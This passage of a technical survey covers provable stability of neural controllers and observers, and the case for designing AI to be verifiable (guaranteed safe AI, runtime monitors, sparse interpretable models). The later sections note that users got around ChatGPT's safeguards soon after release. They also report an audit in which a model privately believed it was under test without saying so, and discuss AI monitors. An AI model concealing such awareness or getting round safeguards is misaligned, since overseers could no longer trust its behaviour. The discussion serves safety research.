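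To enlarge the region, training also needs candidate states. Yang and colleagues first take them from a level set of xᵀSx + eᵀP⁻¹e, where xᵀSx is the Lyapunov function of an LQR controller and P is the steady-state variance of a linear estimator. Dividing by the variance makes an error count for more where the estimator's errors are usually small. This initial guess combines two separate linear designs, and joint training then adapts it to the nonlinear plant.

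### A pendulum and a quadrotor with partial measurements

For the pendulum, the sensor measures the angle, and the motor can deliver a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. From rest, the motor can lift the pendulum directly to upright only from within about 19 degrees of upright. The box allows angles of up to 72 degrees and errors in the angle estimate of up to 18 degrees. Verification took 94 seconds.

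The second plant is a planar quadrotor that must stay 1 metre above the ground. Its horizontal position does not matter, which leaves four state variables (height, tilt and their rates of change) and eight variables in the proof. A lidar sensor measures the distance to the ground along six rays, spread over 27 degrees to either side. For a ray at angle α, the reading is the height divided by cos(θ − α), where θ is the tilt, cut off at 5 metres. Two rays are enough to determine height and tilt, but the observer has to infer both rates. Sum-of-squares methods cannot handle this sensor because its formula is not a polynomial, whereas α,β-CROWN can bound it like any other operation. Verification took 8.9 hours, even though the controller and observer each had only two layers of eight neurons and V was quadratic.

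As with full measurement, training depended on restricting the decrease condition to the sublevel set. When Yang and colleagues imposed it on the whole box, the gradient search always found violations.

Shi and colleagues applied certified training, which optimises the verifier's bounds, to the same two plants. The last column of the table gives the certified region as a share of the box they list.

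| Plant | Trained on | Training time | Verification time | Certified region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle only | counterexamples | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.26 | 27% |
| Pendulum, angle only | certified bounds | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.23 | 52% |
| Quadrotor, lidar | counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0007% |
| Quadrotor, lidar | certified bounds | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

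On the quadrotor, the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours, and the certified region became 164 times as large. Without the regions stored during training, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours. Even with them, it processed 2.7 billion pieces, about 18 times as many as for the quadrotor with full measurement.

In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The new region still fills only 0.1% of a box that has a volume of about 0.001 and allows height deviations of only 10 centimetres and errors of 5 centimetres in the height estimate. A box with the same proportions and the volume of the certified region would allow about 4 centimetres of height deviation, 15 degrees of tilt and 2 centimetres of error in the height estimate. The controllers probably work far outside such regions. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues'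 controller recovered from an initial height error of half a metre.

The pendulum comparison is less reliable. For the weak motor, Yang and colleagues list a box with a volume of about 2.5, which is too small to contain a region of volume 6.26. Shi and colleagues list the same motor with a box of volume 23.4, but Yang and colleagues used that box for a motor about four times as strong. The weak motor could bring the pendulum directly to upright from only about 15% of the states in the larger box, so it could not achieve a certified share of 52%. The table therefore probably compares controllers for the stronger motor. The papers also disagree about the lidar, which Shi and colleagues describe as having four rays.

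An operator relying on one of these certificates needs a bound on the initial estimation error e, because the certified region consists of pairs (x, e) and the sensors do not measure e.

### Recurrent controllers and matrix inequalities

A recurrent network can do the work of both controller and observer, because it carries a hidden state s from one step to the next. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, use networks of the form

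s(t+1) = A₁s(t) + A₂w(t) + A₃y(t),

u(t) = C₁s(t) + C₂w(t) + C₃y(t),

w(t) = tanh(D₁s(t) + D₂y(t)).

Their Lyapunov function is the quadratic V = zᵀPz, where z = (x, s) combines the plant's state x and the hidden state s. As in the fixed-policy method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, the proof replaces each neuron with a quadratic inequality and then requires a matrix to be definite.

The search stops being convex once the weights can change too, because the condition multiplies them by P. Gu and colleagues rewrite the condition in terms of Q = P⁻¹, so that the only remaining obstacle is the inverse of Q. They replace this inverse with a lower bound that is linear in Q. With a single variable, the bound is

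1/q ≥ 2p − p²q,

which holds for every positive q and p and is exact at q = 1/p. The right-hand side is the tangent to the curve 1/q at that point. Any weights that satisfy the condition with the tangent also satisfy the original one, although some stable controllers fail it.

Training alternates between a policy gradient step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a semidefinite program, which projects them to the nearest weights that satisfy the condition, using the previous P for the tangent. The program always has a solution because the previous solution satisfies the new condition. Every controller is therefore provably stable after projection, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

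Gu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, using 16 neurons and 16 hidden state variables. The controllers converged on all six in the sample trajectories. Controllers trained with ordinary policy gradient failed from some starts on every task except lane keeping, where the car is stable even without control. The projected controllers also earned at least as much reward. However, the projection uses the plant's equations and starts from a matrix P designed for a linear output-feedback controller, while ordinary policy gradient has neither. On three tasks, the reward reached its final level in a single step, which suggests that the projection supplied much of the performance.

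Five of the six plants are linear, and the sixth is a pendulum with only its angle measured. Gu and colleagues bound the pendulum's nonlinearity as Yin and colleagues do, here for angles within 1.4 radians of upright, so the proof requires trajectories to stay in that range. They also set the pendulum's required decay rate to 1, which ensures that V never rises but does not prove convergence. The motor has no torque limit. The pendulum certificate of Yang and colleagues is stronger in all these respects, but the matrix method handles an example with 18 variables without splitting a box.

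Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, extend this approach to disturbances. Their networks also allow neurons to depend on one another's outputs within a step. They require the rate of change of V to be at most a chosen function of the disturbance d and an output z, rather than requiring V to decrease. If that function is γ²‖d‖² − ‖z‖², the integral of ‖z‖² over time is at most γ² times the integral of ‖d‖², plus a constant that depends on the initial state. Setting the function to zero gives ordinary stability. The designer can also train for reward on a more detailed simulator than the model used in the proof. Unlike the Youla-REN, the method needs no stabilising base controller. The examples are a pendulum and a flexible rod on a cart.

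### Imitating a controller and its observer

*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) starts from a controller and observer that already work but take too long to compute. The example is a chemical reactor whose state variables are temperature and concentration, and the sensor measures only the concentration. The controller uses model predictive control, and the observer is an extended Kalman filter, which updates its estimate using a linear approximation of the plant. A recurrent network learns to produce the same control inputs from the same sensor readings, without explicitly estimating the state. The network takes 0.06 milliseconds per step, compared with 193 milliseconds for the original controller and observer.

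Alongside the imitation loss, Xie and colleagues train a quadratic V of the plant's state and the network's hidden state. They require

τV(t+2) + V(t+1) − (1 + τ)V(t) ≤ −S(t),

where S is positive away from the target and training also chooses τ ≥ 0. This is a multi-step condition like the one Long and colleagues use for reinforcement learning policies, so V may rise for a step. The true states are unknown in the training data, so the loss uses the Kalman filter's estimates instead.

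Xie and colleagues prove that if every trajectory satisfies the condition, up to an allowance for measurement noise, the state ends up in a bounded neighbourhood of the target. They checked the condition only by simulation, so they did not prove that the network is stable. None of their 150,000 simulated runs, each 80 steps long with a random start and bounded noise, violated the condition. They conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most one run in 10,000 would violate it. This bound applies to runs with the same distribution of starts and noise as in the simulations, and gives no guarantee for a particular starting state. They write that they use V to improve training, not to certify the network over its full domain.

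V did improve training in a test where the expert was weaker and planned only one step ahead. From 2,000 random starts, the expert and a network trained only to imitate it both succeeded in 1,208 cases. The network trained with V succeeded in all of these and in 101 more. The Lyapunov term therefore made the imitating network more stable and also corrected some of the expert's failures.

### Noise, disturbances and camera images

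Yang and colleagues assume in their certificates that the sensors have no noise and the observer's model matches the plant exactly, so only the initial conditions are uncertain. Sensor noise generally prevents the state from converging to a point. For the scalar plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with u = −1.5x, a reading that is wrong by at most ε changes the input by at most 1.5ε. The earlier bound for imitated controllers then shows only that the state ends up within 3ε of zero, or arbitrarily close to that range. Noise also adds variables to the verification problem. With an independent error on each of six lidar rays, the quadrotor proof would have 14 variables instead of eight.

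The scalar bound also applies to a network that estimates the position from camera images, if ε is its largest error. If the network were never wrong by more than 1 centimetre, the state would end up within about 3 centimetres of the target. But that error limit must hold for every image the camera could record in the region, and a set of test images cannot establish that. Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work. The main obstacle is that α,β-CROWN needs a formula h that turns each state into a reading. The lidar has one, but a camera's reading also depends on lighting, textures and anything else in view. The number of pixels matters less, because α,β-CROWN splits the box of states and errors, not the image.

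*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents an observer that estimates both the state and an unknown disturbance. Wang, Liu and colleagues first train it to make a quadratic Lyapunov function V decrease at sampled errors, which is quick, and then adjust the weights until a matrix inequality holds for all errors. This resembles starting joint training from a good initial point, and they report that it is much faster than imposing the matrix inequality from the start. They tested the observer on a drone near the ground, an underwater vehicle and a model of the X-29 aircraft.

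The certificate of Wang and colleagues covers the observer's error but not the whole loop. It assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance can change, and here the disturbance includes the nonlinear part of the plant's motion. That part changes quickly if the state does, so the limit may hold only if the controller already keeps the plant under control. A proof for the whole loop would have to remove this circularity. Guarantees of stability by construction also weaken in this setting. Barbara and colleagues show that when a plant is nonlinear, only partly measured and subject to disturbances, the Youla-REN no longer guarantees that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. The response to unknown disturbances still remains bounded.

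### Certifying a fixed policy that has memory

If a policy acts only on the current reading, its certificate needs no variables beyond the plant's state. The input u = π(h(x)) is a function of that state, so the fixed-policy methods for full measurement apply. But such a policy may be unable to stabilise the plant. For example, if a controller measures only the position of a frictionless cart, any force that depends continuously on position alone conserves energy, as a spring does, so the cart never settles.

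Policies for partly measured plants therefore often have memory, and the closed loop then includes the hidden state. Two runs with the same plant state can continue differently if their hidden states differ, so V has to depend on both. An LSTM with 64 units carries 128 numbers from step to step, which makes 132 variables on a plant with four state variables. Splitting the box already took billions of pieces for the lidar quadrotor, with eight variables, so it is impractical with 132. The matrix condition of Gu and colleagues scales better, and for fixed weights it does not need the tangent approximation. But it requires a plant that is linear apart from bounded terms, and it does not directly cover an LSTM, which multiplies signals together.

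The loop also needs an equilibrium value s\* for the hidden state. When the plant is at its target and the hidden state is at s\*, the network must leave the hidden state unchanged and output exactly u\*. The networks of Gu and colleagues have no constant terms, so s\* = 0 works automatically. Xie and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the network towards having such an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning enforces neither condition, so a trained policy may hold the plant slightly off target or keep cycling through several hidden states.

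Gu and colleagues bound the plant's distance from the target by a multiple of its initial distance, but only if the controller's hidden state starts at zero. If the policy starts with a hidden state left over from an earlier task, the bound also has to include the size of that state. Always resetting the hidden state makes certification easier, because the proof then has to cover only the hidden states that can arise after a reset.

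If the existing policy has no memory and was trained with full measurement, its owner could freeze its weights and use the method of Yang and colleagues to train only an observer and a Lyapunov function. The certificate would then cover the original policy together with the new observer. Yang and colleagues train all three networks and do not test this option. Freezing the policy could fail where joint training succeeds. If the policy's output changes sharply with small changes in the state estimate, it may tolerate less estimation error than any observer can guarantee, and only joint training can make the policy less sensitive.

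## Whether AI systems in general should be designed to be verifiable

Most of the formal stability proofs described so far cover neural controllers that researchers trained or restricted with the proof in mind. One could conclude that developers of powerful AI should also build it for verification, instead of training it first and looking for a proof afterwards. That argument has four premises:

1. Testing cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.
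2. Proofs about learned systems succeed mainly when designers shape the systems for them. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, comes close to this in a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), where he urges designers to build systems whose safety they can formally verify.
3. What works for small controllers also works for much larger and more general systems. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes a related claim, that people can train certificates for systems too complex for anyone to write a certificate by hand.
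4. Systems built for verification can compete with systems that are not. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this plausible.

Research on controllers only partly supports the claim that proofs depend on design. Joint training has produced large certified regions for nonlinear plants, but Yin et al. and Schwan et al. certified policies that were already trained. Nobody has compared the two approaches with the same certifier.

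### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails

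Yang and colleagues' planar quadrotor proof has the same structure. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is the set of Lyapunov conditions, and its verifier is α,β-CROWN. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. On their scales, the quadrotor's verifier would reach level 9 of 10, because it gives a sound proof that is too long for a person to read. The hand-written equations would reach at least level 4 of 5, but the specification only level 3 of 7, because it covers one limited property that is easy to express.

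The approach does not require developers to train the AI in any particular way. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI, as long as the verifier succeeds. So they mainly propose designing the surrounding system for verification, whereas joint training changes the network itself.

They also endorse changing the network. They summarise a later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, which sets out 15 principles for provable guarantees. These include using formal methods while designing and training AI components, and proving properties of the components separately before combining the proofs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had also suggested building AI from modules, such as a predictive model and a state estimator, whose guarantees can be combined.

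Control theory supports verifying a system's parts separately only under certain conditions. A stabilising controller and a convergent observer can form a loop whose state diverges to infinity, unless the controller also tolerates the observer's errors. Designers of modular AI would likewise have to prove how much error each module tolerates from the others.

### Whether the advocates rely on neural certificates

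Dalrymple and colleagues do not mention Lyapunov functions or neural certificates in their main text. Their closest reference is to a 2023 paper by Abate and colleagues on quantitative verification with neural networks, which they cite as an example of training components with provable guarantees.

Neural certificates have a larger role in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann, its director, calls Lyapunov functions the "canonical example" of a certificate and suggests learned certificates for problems such as proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on supermartingale certificates, which serve as Lyapunov functions for systems with randomness.

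Ammann recommends certificates because checking one is much easier than finding it, so AI can do the search while a small trusted program does the checking. But she does not argue that the controller must be trained to be certifiable. Inferring from jointly trained controllers that AI systems in general should be designed to be verifiable is therefore a separate step, which neither she nor Dalrymple and colleagues take.

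Ammann's reason also depends on the type of certificate. Calafiore and El Ghaoui could recheck theirs with an eigenvalue calculation. For the planar quadrotor, however, Yang and colleagues spent far longer on checking than on training. Checking became faster than training only when Shi and colleagues trained on the verifier's bounds. Fast checking of neural Lyapunov functions can therefore depend on designing for verification. This supports the argument better than Ammann's own text does.

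The programme began in 2024, aiming to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA said it had cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities that phase was meant to develop. It moved the phase's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

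### No agreed specification of harm

The specification for a pendulum is that its state converges to upright. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable specification exists for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to determine what the chatbot believes.

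A substitute that is easier to measure than the real goal can fail once a capable system optimises for it. The cart-pole policies of Bastani and colleagues are a small-scale example, since they earned full reward without being stable. A proof that they keep the pole up would have been valid but would not have revealed the instability.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. They also recommend specifying the whole system's behaviour when its components are hard to specify. Nobody can write down what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly, for example, but a rule that a car must not hit anything is much easier to formalise. This helps when the harm is physical and localised, but much less with a general assistant, whose harms can include bad medical advice,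 manipulation and insecure code.

### No trusted model of the world

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Model error already matters for much simpler systems, such as the three-dimensional quadrotor of Dai and colleagues, whose Lyapunov function did not always decrease under the drone's original equations.

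One response is to learn the world model in a form that a program can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic version of it for verification. This resembles joint training, with the world model in place of the controller. But accurate predictions would not be enough. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions.

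Dalrymple and colleagues propose building uncertainty into the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99% for a system that acts once a second for a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. The bound is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm, but a tighter one would require knowing which errors are harmful.

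People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is to model a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for all of them. The trade-off is similar to the one with loose bounds on a neuron. If the set is too narrow, the proof may not apply to real people, and if it is too wide, few useful actions can be proved safe.

They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an AI pursuing one plan needs to predict only what is relevant to that plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover in advance everything the AI might do. Even if the AI has an accurate model, its overseers may not have one they can trust.

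Their last reply is more persuasive. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets others challenge them. That is a good reason to write down world models, but it doesn't make the models accurate.

### A handful of variables

The stability proofs of Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues involve at most eight variables, while large language models have billions of parameters. The number of parameters is one obstacle but may not be the main one, because Korda's method handles networks of up to 30 layers on suitable plants. Another obstacle is that a verifier has to cover every input, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Splitting that set into regions would probably help less than splitting a box of pendulum states, because changing one word can reverse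 the meaning of an instruction.

Undecidability is a weaker objection, because a designer needs only one system for which a proof succeeds.

Omohundro expects the need for formal methods and the technology behind them to change quickly, and Ammann wants fleets of AI agents to write formally verified software and models. AI has already helped prove new theorems about Lyapunov stability. Better provers could find shorter arguments than branch-and-bound does, both for finished systems and for those designed to be verified. They would make proofs easier to produce, but people would still have to decide what to prove and which world model to trust.

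### The incentive to use the better system

A developer who accepts weaker performance to get a proof may lose customers to one who does not. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified tools and software but says using them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

In control, requiring a proof can reduce performance negligibly, as on Barbara and colleagues' linearised cart-pole, or substantially, as on most of Donti and colleagues' plants. These results are weak evidence of how much performance a general AI system would lose under the same requirement.

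Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, applying them to a new system will take relatively little work, whereas developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each system. There is little sign of this so far with neural controllers. The software can be reused, but each new plant needs its own training run, Lyapunov function and proof.

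Regulation could change the incentive. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass strict safety certification, and they want similar requirements for AI above some level of risk. Ammann doubts that a consensus on gatekeepers will form in time, which suggests that such requirements will not come soon.

### Proving something smaller

Much of the case for formal verification still holds despite these objections if the goal is more modest, because some properties can be specified without defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list several they consider achievable, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

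They also include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This property is narrow if it means refusing a fixed list of sequences, but proving that a machine can never make anything dangerous would require far more biology than anyone knows. Hatfield-Dodds says one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Another option is to verify a small component that limits what an unverified AI can do. Ammann describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that covers the behaviour of all three together. For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with |u| at most 1. The backup u = −1.5x, clipped to the limit, moves every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.9 closer to zero. Before each step, the monitor computes the state that the main controller's input would produce. If that state has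 |x| > 0.9, the monitor applies the backup's input instead. A state that starts within 0.9 of zero therefore stays there forever, even if the main controller is a trillion-parameter network that nobody understands.

The proof needs only the plant's equation, the backup and one comparison. This weakens the case for designing the AI itself to be verifiable, because only the monitor and the backup need to be easy to verify. The guarantee is weaker than stability, though, because the main controller could hold the state at 0.5 indefinitely by applying u = −0.5, and the monitor would never intervene.

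The method also requires a known boundary between safe and unsafe states and a backup that works from every state the monitor allows. For a car, a plausible backup is to brake and pull over, though Dalrymple and colleagues stress that simply switching off its controller would be dangerous. The right boundary is much less clear for an AI that gives political advice or writes software, where the harm may appear months after the output.

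Ordinary software provides the best precedent. Ammann reports that a US defence research programme, HACMS, used formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, in real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes HACMS as a "clean-slate" approach, so here too the engineers designed the software to be verified. Ammann adds that the effort such proofs require has grown steeply with system size.

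### Image classifiers and sparse language models

Image classifiers are the closest tested case outside control. Xiao and colleagues' penalty on large weights let their solver verify the network on far more handwritten digits with hardly any loss of accuracy, which supports the claim that training for verification helps. But digits are among the easiest images to classify. The specification also compares only the network's inputs and outputs, so it needs no world model, and meeting it does not guarantee that the answer is right.

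For language models, the nearest comparison is between training models to be understandable and trying to explain ordinary models afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that extracting an understandable policy could be one route to a proof, though understanding a model is not the same as proving something about it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation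 mark, single or double, has only nine connections.

One of these circuits also let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. The model counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in similarly capable dense models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had an AI model write a short rule for each nonzero weight in their sample, describing where in a text the weight matters. A weight passed their test if using it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect of having it, and using it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of weights that passed on the text used to write the rule and the share that passed reliably on new text.

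| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Sparsity raised the share of reliably explained weights about sixfold, but most weights in every model remained unexplained. Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models also failed on new text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that explanations made after training can look plausible even for networks with random weights.

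Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. These drawbacks are much larger than the small loss of accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' classifier, and they make the incentive problem harder for advocates of designing AI to be understood.

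Ordinary models may also be easier to understand than these comparisons suggest. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* studies neurons instead of single weights. He estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron responses in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main function. In an older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but nearly all became so after architectural changes that other researchers had introduced only to improve learning. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, models might become understandable without losing performance, although being able to interpret neurons is still far from proving how a model will behave.

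No one can yet fully explain how a frontier model works. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

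Less complete methods are already useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These difficulties show the limits of explaining a model after training. Whether building for verification would succeed is unknown, since nobody has built a frontier model that way.

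Gao and colleagues have also begun to combine the two approaches. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' internal signals, so that the sparse model can stand in for the original. The results are preliminary, and the method has the same weakness as copying a policy into a decision tree, which is that anything learned from the copy applies to the original only as far as the two behave alike.
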